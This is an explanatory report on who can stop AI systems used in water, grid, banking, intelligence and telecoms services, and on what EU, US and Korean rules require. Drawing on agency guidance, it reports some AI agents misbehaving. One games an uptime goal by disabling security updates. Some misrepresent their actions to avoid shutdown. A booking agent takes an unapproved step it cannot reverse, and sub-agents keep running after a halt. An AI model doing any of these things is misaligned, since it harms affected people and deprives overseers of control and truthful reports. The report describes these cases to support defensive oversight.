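# Oversight requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, defence analysis, finance and communications

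## Who may stop an AI system, and why it matters in these four sectors

Stop authority is the recognised right to halt, limit or disconnect an AI system, together with the working technical means to do so. When an AI system misbehaves in a service that people depend on, the response depends on who holds that right and whether they can use it in time. For example, a night-shift engineer who sees pressure falling in a water main may have a switch that takes the AI off the pumps, but be under a standing order not to use it without a manager's consent. She may instead have the right to stop the AI but no means of doing so, because the model runs on another company's servers.

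Infrastructure companies, armed forces, banks and telephone companies all face some version of the question of who may stop an AI system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use AI systems that can act by themselves only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says that such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice already goes beyond the advice.

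### Organisations, people and machines

The operator is the organisation that runs the service and uses the AI in it: the water company, the bank. The supplier is the company that makes or hosts the AI model, or the product that contains it. In EU law the operator is the "deployer" and the maker is the "provider". (Engineers also call the person at the control desk an operator; "control-room staff" avoids the confusion.)

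Either the supplier or the buyer of an AI system can control its off switch. Who controls it matters most in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led nine agencies in writing the main guidance on AI in such systems, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. They point out that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and that the AI may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be turned on or off, and to keep that control for themselves.

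An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out steps itself, such as sending orders or changing settings. It is usually built around a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Developers connect the model to tools, data sources and a memory, and give it permission to act. Some agents also create further agents to handle parts of a task, which makes it harder to stop them all.

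People can supervise an AI system in two ways. With a human in the loop, the AI's action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, uses both terms in its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC takes "on the loop" to mean active monitoring with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches a dashboard and can only telephone somebody else does not meet this definition. One system can combine the two arrangements, making small adjustments by itself and waiting for approval before large ones.

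### Binding rules, guidance and a change of vocabulary

A binding rule is a law, regulation or mandatory standard whose breach can bring a penalty, such as the EU AI Act. Guidance is an official statement of good practice that is not itself enforceable. Much of the detailed official writing on how to stop an AI system is guidance. CISA and its partners say at the end of their principles that the document imposes no requirements and that any action taken under it is voluntary. The OCC's framework also creates no enforceable standards, though lawyers at Morrison Foerster think it is a useful sign of what examiners may look at. Quartz (2026) reported that when the three federal banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, they said that departing from it would not in itself draw supervisory criticism. The OCC added that the guidance did not cover generative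 AI or AI agents.

A document's wording is only a first clue to whether it is binding. The OCC framework uses "may" for most of the actions it describes for banks. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, human oversight of agents "must" continue through an in-the-loop or on-the-loop arrangement. But the addendum is a technical standard for government bodies, so for a private water company it is only good advice.

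American federal documents from late 2026 may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI. President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. It told federal agencies to use the new terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order defines the new term by reference to the definition of AI already in federal statute, so existing legal definitions are unchanged for now, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* the day after the order.

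An OCC document can use "superintelligence" to mean the software that flags a suspicious card payment, while the technology industry usually uses it to mean a hypothetical machine that outperforms human minds in nearly every field. Agencies also use the new term inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page with both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on it. Anyone looking for the American rules on AI therefore has to search for both terms.

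### Halting, disconnecting and overruling

"Stopping the AI" can mean any of three acts, and they differ in who can perform them and in what they leave behind.

Halting the computation stops the model. Whoever controls the servers can do this, which for a hosted model is the supplier. However, the effects of what the AI has already done may continue. A pump can keep turning at the last speed the AI set. An agent may have started other agents that keep running after it is halted, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the chains of delegation behind them.

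Disconnecting an AI system leaves it running but stops its commands from reaching the equipment, payment system or network. The operator can usually do this alone, even when a supplier hosts the model, provided the system was built with a point where it can be disconnected. In an industrial plant, the operator may use a physical switch or block a network route. For an agent that works through software accounts, the operator withdraws the digital keys it uses to identify itself to other systems. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the plant. An AI set up this way can only advise, so there is very little to disconnect.

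Overruling means a person rejects or replaces one output and lets the system continue. It suits an isolated mistake, such as a maintenance recommendation that an engineer knows is wrong, but it does not work against an error that the system repeats every second.

None of these acts undoes what the AI has already done. *Careful adoption* therefore treats approval before a decision, interruption during a task and reversal afterwards as separate points of control. In a small Australian case, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list in the process. The user had not explicitly approved that step and the agent could not reverse it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre responded by recommending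 a human in the loop to review and approve what agents do. The gym case did little harm, but a payment to the wrong account can likewise be complete before anyone tries to stop the system.

### Running on, and stopping with nothing to take over

An AI system can harm a vital service by continuing to run when it should stop. The service can also collapse if the system stops and nothing replaces it.

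An AI system may keep running when it should be stopped, largely because it acts too fast or its failures are hard to see. Where AI directly controls a plant, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warn, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Agents can also outpace the people who monitor them, and some failures look like success. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which disables security updates because they require a restart. The running-time figures would look excellent despite the missing updates. The agencies also say that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Its own report that it has stopped is therefore weak evidence, and the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

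Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures, where one breakdown sets off the next, because such crises go beyond the assumptions of its training. They want firm bounds on what such systems may do alone. If they are right, the AI is most likely to need stopping during a storm or a market panic, when the staff who would have to take over are already busiest.

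The opposite failure builds up slowly, as people who rely on AI lose the manual skills they would need without it. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre list this risk among the main consequences of bringing AI into a plant. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI gradually to displace workers, leaving fewer chances for anyone to intervene or reverse course. They also describe a circular dependence, in which AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid and protecting communications networks but needs electricity, water and communications to run. A fault in a distant data centre can also stop an AI system without anyone deciding to stop it, and the American Security Project argued in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that such interruptions can now put vital national functions at risk.

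An operator can fail to stop a faulty AI system or stop a sound one, and precautions against either mistake can make the other more likely. An automatic cut-out that trips at small anomalies protects against a runaway system, but its false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and tire the staff who must respond. A company that tries to avoid every shutdown teaches its staff to leave a system running even when they doubt it.

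Two provisions ease the conflict. A safe state is a condition in which equipment or a service can remain without harm while the AI is off. A fallback is the manual procedure or simpler automation that keeps the service running in the meantime. A safe state may not be enough on its own, because a town still needs water even if its pump is safe when stopped. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre ask for thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and for failsafe mechanisms that hand each AI-run process back to traditional automation or to people. The OCC has a similar aim for banks, which should be able to contain and recover from an AI failure while critical business continues.

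In practice, the authority to stop an AI system depends partly on having a fallback. An engineer who knows that switching off the AI will leave a district without water can seldom use her right to stop it.

### Four deployments

The relative importance of these problems depends on what the AI can do on its own and on the time to harm, which is the time between an AI error and irreversible damage. The four deployments below, one for each sector, are invented. Their times to harm are rough assumptions for comparison, since real ones depend on the particular plant, market or network.

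| Deployment | What the AI does unaided | What waits for a person | Rough time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping system at a water utility | Advises on the day's pumping plan; adjusts pump speeds within limits that engineers set | Starting or shutting down a pump; any change to the limits | Minutes to hours |
| Trading and payments agent at a bank | Places trades and sends payments below a fixed amount | Larger sums; payments to new recipients | Seconds to minutes |
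| Language model for an intelligence analyst | Selects and condenses incoming reports | Every use of the summary | Hours to days; less in a crisis |
| Settings agent in a mobile network | Changes signal strength, antenna angle and the rules for passing calls between masts | Software updates; taking a mast out of service | Seconds to minutes |

Staff at the water utility can stop the AI in the most familiar way, by disconnecting it and letting older automation run the pumps according to the water level in the tanks. Full tanks often give them hours to do this. But an abrupt change in pump speed can send a pressure wave down a main and burst it long before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. Only a fixed limit on how fast the speed may change will help with that error.

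While a person at a bank overrules one bad trade, the agent will have placed others. Halting the agent stops new orders but leaves the bank holding whatever the agent has bought, so reaching a safe state also requires a person to decide what to do with those holdings. Pendleton and colleagues write that a failed model at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might leave pipes dry. That comparison is fair for a fraud filter but greatly understates the risk from an agent that moves money. The OCC ranks risk by consequence, and observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a possible attack in which an intruder takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses,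 inherits the agent's wide permissions and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

The analyst's language model controls no equipment, and closing the program stops it. It can do harm only through the judgment of people who use its output. A human is formally in the loop at every step, but the analyst approves summaries without being able to see what they omit. If the model leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, or makes up a plausible detail, the error may reach a briefing and then influence a military decision. Stopping the model does not correct the summaries already in circulation, so someone has to find and withdraw them. The fallback is to read the original reports, which takes staff and time that the service may have cut from its plans when it bought the system.

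A single wrong rule copied to thousands of mobile masts can leave a region unable to make emergency calls. Staff are on the loop, monitoring the agent without approving each change, so it can finish before they have understood the first alarm. Switching the agent off leaves the bad settings in place, so engineers need a stored copy of the last settings that worked, a quick way to restore them, and a route to the masts that does not run over the broken network.

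## Finding out which rules apply

To find out whether it must be able to stop its AI system, an organisation has to check both the country's general AI law, if there is one, and the rules of its own sector. General AI laws get more attention, but they cover less of these four sectors than their titles suggest. The EU AI Act will require a stop function for some systems from December 2027, but not for a bank's trading agent. Montana's legislature considered a similar requirement in 2025 but removed it before passing the bill.

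### Six questions, in order

1. Where do people use the system or its output? The EU AI Act binds operators in the EU, and also suppliers and operators elsewhere if people use the output in the EU. A company that runs a Spanish wind farm from Texas cannot assume that only American law counts.
2. Which service does the system touch? The answer should name the service, such as drinking water or card payments, and not the technology. It should also record whether the government has formally designated the organisation as critical, since some rules may depend on that.
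3. Does the system act, or only advise? Most real systems do both, so the answer is a list of the outputs that take effect without a person and a list of those that wait for one.
4. Does a general AI law cover this use? It is quickest to check the law's exclusions first (military use, for example), then its list of covered uses, then the exemptions from that list.
5. Which sector regulator supervises the service? Every operator has to answer this, whatever the general AI law provides, because sector rules apply to a service with or without AI in it.
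6. Is each duty binding, and is it in force today? A binding duty may have a start date a year away, and a regulator may already expect something that no law requires.

In the EU, the supplier classifies its product according to the purpose it has declared. The operator should get that classification in writing, because its own duties depend on it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by giving it a new purpose legally becomes its "provider" and takes on the provider's duties, even if it didn't intend to. This could happen to a water company that connects a general-purpose language model to its pressure alarms. The original supplier must then normally help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a supplier doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that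 its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Operators should therefore read the supplier's terms of use before buying.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. A system can enter that class through EU product law, for instance as a safety component of a lift or a medical device, or through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. Annex III matters most to utilities, banks and networks. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use it omits is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it could do great damage, unless the Commission adds it through a further legal act.

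The critical infrastructure entry in *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Much of the AI that a utility is likely to buy is not a safety component, so this entry does not cover it.

The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The 2026 regulation also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6. Paragraph 1a removes systems that organisations use solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Paragraph 1b brings back any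 AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its supplier sells it as an efficiency tool.

*Recital 55*, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components somewhat differently, as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. By that description, an AI alarm that watches water pressure is a safety component, but the AI that runs the pumps might not be, because the waterworks depends on it. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so paragraph 1b ought to prevail where the two conflict. However, the duties do not apply yet, and the courts have not had to decide the question.

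The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies the draft guidelines, gives as examples of high-risk AI a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system, a fire-alarm controller in a data centre and a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. Its examples of AI that is not high-risk are demand forecasting for an electricity grid, a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, a system that optimises a telecommunications network, and systems that only monitor for cyberattacks.

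The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown, but not one that detects them so that a human operator can check them. Plenty of real products would fit both descriptions. The Commission also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability and electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

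In the excluded systems, usually either the AI does not itself change anything in the plant or the existing safety systems keep working if it fails. An operator who wants to argue that its system is not high-risk should be able to document at least one of these. Having a person review the output is not enough. The Commission's draft states that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring such involvement. A supplier also cannot avoid it by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission would judge AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

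The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a system is high-risk only if its operator is also a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that a national government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software would be high-risk at a designated water company but not at an undesignated one. The infrastructure entry in Annex III does not contain this condition, so it rests on the Commission's interpretation, and the draft is not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even after that, only the EU Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

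For finance, Annex III lists only two kinds of use. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, with an exception for AI that detects fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Trading and payments are not listed, because the heading above these entries covers people's access to essential services, not the stability of banks or markets. A model that scores applications for small personal loans is therefore high-risk, while an AI agent that could lose a bank hundreds of millions in minutes is not. Lending to companies is mostly outside the high-risk class too, because the Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies, even where the owner personally backs the loan.

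The same part of the list covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and ambulances. This includes the software in an emergency control room but not the telephone network that carries the call.

A supplier whose product is on the list can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The supplier must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals cannot qualify. The supplier has to document its reasoning before the product goes on the market and register the system in an official database. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to help few infrastructure companies, because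 a system that directly protects a plant does more than a narrow or preparatory task.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that an organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether that organisation is a ministry or a private contractor. The exclusion is limited to those purposes, so if a police force starts to use an army's analysis tool in criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. Annex III lists law enforcement as one of its areas.

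### The stop function and the duty to suspend

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

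The supplier has some discretion in meeting these duties. It has to provide each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it may either build a measure into the product or specify one for the operator to put in place. An operator could therefore receive a machine without a disconnecting switch and have to add one by following the manual.

Article 14 also does not require the service to keep running once the system has reached a safe state. The Act comes closest to requiring a fallback in Article 15, which gives technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as an optional way for a supplier to achieve robustness.

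Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement makes the night-shift engineer's standing order a legal matter. If she may not touch the switch without a manager's consent, and the manager is asleep, her employer will find it hard to show that it gave her the authority to oversee the system. Article 26 leaves operators free to organise their own resources, so the company could give the authority to someone else, provided that person is present.

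Operators must also monitor the system. If they have reason to consider that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and they must suspend its use. Nobody needs to have come to harm first. An operator that has signed away its ability to switch the system off cannot meet this duty, which is a good reason to settle the point in the contract. (Serious incidents bring separate reporting duties.)

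Most of the remaining duties concern records and information. Operators must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law. An operator that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

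### Why these duties do not apply yet

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU product law regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the whole Act with every insertion and deletion marked, which is easier to use than the amending regulation.

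In the preamble, the European Union argued that keeping to August 2026 would have raised costs without making the duties effective. It said that the technical standards that would tell suppliers how to comply were late, as were the official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The argument has some force for Article 14, because "a halt in a safe state" means something different in a power station and in a call centre, and a supplier without a standard has to guess what an inspector will accept. It is weaker for Article 26, because an operator doesn't need a European standard to give a trained person the authority to switch something off.

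The delay also exempts more systems, because the AI Act does not apply to high-risk systems on the market before the start date, now sixteen months later, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported objections made while the delay was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and saw an incentive to bring the riskiest systems to market early, since they carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the original Act, warned that a recruitment system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely.

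The final text largely bears them out. According to its preamble, what matters is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If a supplier sells one AI pump controller in November 2027, it can still sell more in 2031 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the system's age, but a privately owned utility has no such deadline.

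How much this matters depends on how often a system changes. Suppliers of hosted language models replace them every few months, and some of those replacements will surely count as significant changes. Control equipment in a waterworks may run unchanged for twenty years, so the gap is probably widest in physical infrastructure. The test is also awkward to apply. The original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the supplier did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and a system that was exempt from the start may never have had that assessment. An operator who buys before December 2027 can avoid the problem by requiring the abilities in Article 14 in the purchase contract.

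Some of the Act's obligations already apply, and the amending regulation did not suspend them, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes. The most relevant to every operator is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. As amended, it requires suppliers and operators to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

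### Montana, California and the US federal government

The United States has no general federal AI law that binds private operators, and bills that would create powers to shut systems down have not become law. A few states have written rules for AI in critical infrastructure. Such rules can change a lot between introduction and passage, as Montana's did.

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Senate Bill 212, contained an unusually clear duty to be able to stop an AI system. Where an AI system controlled a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part, the operator had to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the operator had to consider the disruption that might follow. It also had to have a risk management policy with a fallback for running the facility without the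 AI, review that policy every year, and test it.

The Montana Legislature passed a much smaller version, without the fallback, the annual test or the duty to disable the AI. The enacted section requires the operator to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator does not have to write this policy until after it has deployed the system, and a plan it has prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

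The enacted duty is also narrower in scope. It applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. It excludes cybersecurity and networking technologies, most chatbots with an acceptable-use policy, and systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The wording of that last exclusion is close to the EU's exemptions.

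The change in the Act's wording also affects future regulation. The Act mainly limits government in Montana, requiring any restriction on the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed several such interests, including ensuring that people could shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control. The enacted version replaces that interest with ensuring only that the facility develops a policy. The list is not closed, so a county that wanted to require a stop switch could still argue that the requirement serves a compelling interest, but it could not rely on the list to show this.

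The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), by Senator McNerney, took a stricter approach for a smaller group. The version of 26 March 2025 applied only to state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure, which included transport, energy, communications, emergency services and financial services. Such an agency would have to monitor its AI in real time, and a person would have to review and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. This human-in-the-loop requirement is impractical for a system that adjusts settings every second. The bill therefore exempted existing automated systems where the oversight "would cause an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The exemption is sensible, but it removes the duty for the fast systems that are hardest to supervise.

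That text was a proposal and created no duty by itself. The 2025–26 legislative session is over, so the bill has either become law or lapsed. An agency should check the bill's final entry in the Legislature's public record before deciding whether the approval rule applies. The March 2025 text did not cover private companies, so they do not need to wait for the result of that check.

US federal agencies have their own rules for using AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees their spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, including dams, electricity grids and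 emergency services.

An agency must test a high-impact AI system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also ensure that people oversee the system and can intervene, and that the system has a suitable fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

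M-25-21 binds agencies as an instruction from OMB, the president's budget office, but agencies are not fined for breaching it and members of the public cannot enforce it in court. It does not cover national security systems or private businesses such as utilities and banks, though a company that runs AI for an agency may find the same requirements in its contract. OMB can replace a memorandum without a vote in Congress, and M-25-21 replaced one that was barely a year old, so anyone relying on it should first check that it is still current.

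### South Korea

South Korea is ahead of the EU in that its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, already applies, having taken effect on 22 January 2026. The Act also uses the term "high-impact", for AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in areas that it lists. These include energy supply, drinking water production, nuclear facilities, transport, healthcare and decisions such as loan screening. The Act does not list trading or telephone networks, but the government can add areas by decree. The Act exempts AI that is used solely for defence or national security and that a decree identifies as such.

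A business that provides high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and human management and supervision of the system. Unlike Article 14, the Act does not spell out a stop function. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so a utility that buys a system solely for its own control room must first establish whether it is such a business or only a user. A business that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry for a ruling, an option the EU does not offer.

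The maximum administrative fine is light, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would start imposing fines. The duties are already in force and remain binding during the grace period.

### The four deployments

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the four invented deployments. The American column assumes a private operator for every deployment except the analyst's tool.

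| Deployment | Acts or advises | EU AI Act | General AI rules in the US | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Sector authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping system at a water utility | Both | Planning is outside; speed control is uncertain. Any high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | No federal rule; in Montana, possibly a risk management policy | Possibly high-impact; duties in force | Water and cybersecurity regulators |
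| Trading and payments agent at a bank | Acts below a limit | Not high-risk | No federal rule | Not in a listed area | Banking and market supervisors |
| Language model for an intelligence analyst | Advises | Excluded if the use is exclusively military or for national security | Outside M-25-21 if it is part of a national security system | Excluded if solely for defence or security and named by decree | The ministry or service itself |
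| Settings agent in a mobile network | Acts | Outside under the Commission's draft, but open to challenge | No federal rule; Montana excludes networking technologies | Not in a listed area | Telecommunications regulator |

The pumping system is the hardest to classify. Planning the day's pumping is optimisation, which the EU Act leaves out. Adjusting pump speeds is also optimisation, but a sudden change can burst a main, and paragraph 1b covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the fixed limit on how fast the speed can change is in separate equipment that works whatever the AI does, the utility may be able to argue that a failure of the AI alone endangers nobody, much as the Commission argues for the gas pipeline tool. That argument fails if the limit is a setting inside the AI product. The utility would also struggle to have the planning and speed-control functions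 judged separately if they work together to run the pumps.

No general AI law in the table requires anyone to be able to stop the bank's trading agent, so that requirement has to come from financial regulation. The bank should still watch for changes in how it uses the agent. Assessing individuals for overdrafts, for example, is on the EU's list, and it would be on South Korea's if it amounts to loan screening.

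The Commission's draft puts AI that optimises a mobile network outside the high-risk class, without distinguishing between a tool that suggests settings and an agent that changes them on thousands of masts by itself. The Commission published that draft in May 2026, two months before paragraph 1b appeared in the Official Journal. An agent whose error could leave a region unable to call an ambulance looks very much like a system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that the harm is indirect, because it happens only if someone needs help while the network is down. That argument is reasonable, but a network company would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to build a stop function, which it needs anyway.

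Fewer rules in general AI law apply to the intelligence service than to the other operators, but its position depends most on who is using the tool, which can change without attracting attention. If the service lends the tool to a police force or a civilian agency, the exclusions no longer cover that use, and the service has to start again from the first question. The other operators should do the same whenever a supplier changes the product's declared purpose or an update gives the AI control over something new.

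## Energy, water and other physical infrastructure

Companies that run power grids, reactors and waterworks can draw on detailed official advice about stopping an AI system, but nobody can fine them for ignoring it. The binding rules in these industries are mostly older and rarely mention AI. They apply whether a person or a program operates the equipment, and they cover who must be at the controls, whose instructions others must follow and what backup must exist.

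### Turning the joint guidance into steps

The most complete advice is the December 2025 joint guidance led by CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Its 25 pages of recommendations are organised under four broad principles, but an operator can work through them in the order it would buy and install a system.

The agencies want operators to check, before buying an AI system, whether an established technology would do the job, and then to weigh security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. Their hypothetical example is an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. It also records what would happen if the AI were wrong, which in this case is only that someone would replace a part too early. An error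 by an AI that opens circuit breakers would be much more serious. In its summary, the US National Security Agency, one of the partners, tells operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

When negotiating the contract, the buyer should keep control over when AI features are on or off, and ask where the model runs and whether the product can work on site without a continuous connection to the supplier. A device that needs the supplier's cloud will stop whenever the connection fails, so the buyer has to plan for that as well as for shutdowns it chooses itself. The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without that notice, control-room staff may have no reason to suspect a faulty system, even if they have the right to switch it off.

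The agencies suggest testing the AI in simple simulations first, because they are quick to repeat, and then on realistic test systems that include actual control hardware. The AI should go into the working plant for further tests only after these two stages. A simulation can show whether the AI chooses sensible settings, but real hardware is more likely to reveal that a command arrives two seconds late.

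Once the system is live, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but they do not call for a ban. Where an AI does update the control logic, they recommend requiring a person to intervene at certain points, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold, when a second sensor disagrees with the first, or when the plant changes state, such as from normal running to start-up.

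The agencies say operators have to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, and that these should cover both performance and safety. Staff also need a record of a "known good state" they can restore the equipment to. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise recommends defining the conditions for disabling an AI's autonomy while responding to a risk.

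Good thresholds are hard to choose because real faults are rare. The agencies advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the rate of real problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a pumping station has a real fault during one hour in every thousand. A monitor detects 99% of the bad hours but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. In a thousand hours, it will raise about one true alarm and ten false ones. If every alarm returned the station to non-AI control, about ten of every eleven returns would be unnecessary. That is tolerable if the change is smooth and costs little. If it disturbs the plant, the threshold should probably also depend on a second, independent measurement.

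The last step is to add AI failures to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. The agencies reason that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole plant to fail. A useful procedure would treat a frozen output, a lost connection and a plausible but wrong setting as separate failures, because staff will take much longer to notice the wrong setting than the other two.

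The agencies also write in the guidance that AI systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI can make up plausible but false information. They expect companies to use language models mainly in their business networks, on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. A language model might therefore draft a work order, but it should not decide whether a gas valve is safe to reopen.

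A large grey area lies between those two. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory, describes an on-premises AI tool meant to help grid control room staff with alarms. Such a tool doesn't formally make safety decisions, but if it describes a serious alarm as routine, the person reading the description may make the wrong decision. An operator that takes the agencies' warning seriously would keep the original alarms on the screen next to the AI's descriptions.

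All of these steps are voluntary. In April 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* announced work on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. The profile will also be voluntary, but it could count as one of the frameworks that operators in Montana must consider.

### Authority in the grid control room

North America's high-voltage electricity grid has firmer rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards, which become enforceable in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under the Federal Power Act. The Federal Register (2026) published FERC's approval of more standards in February. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

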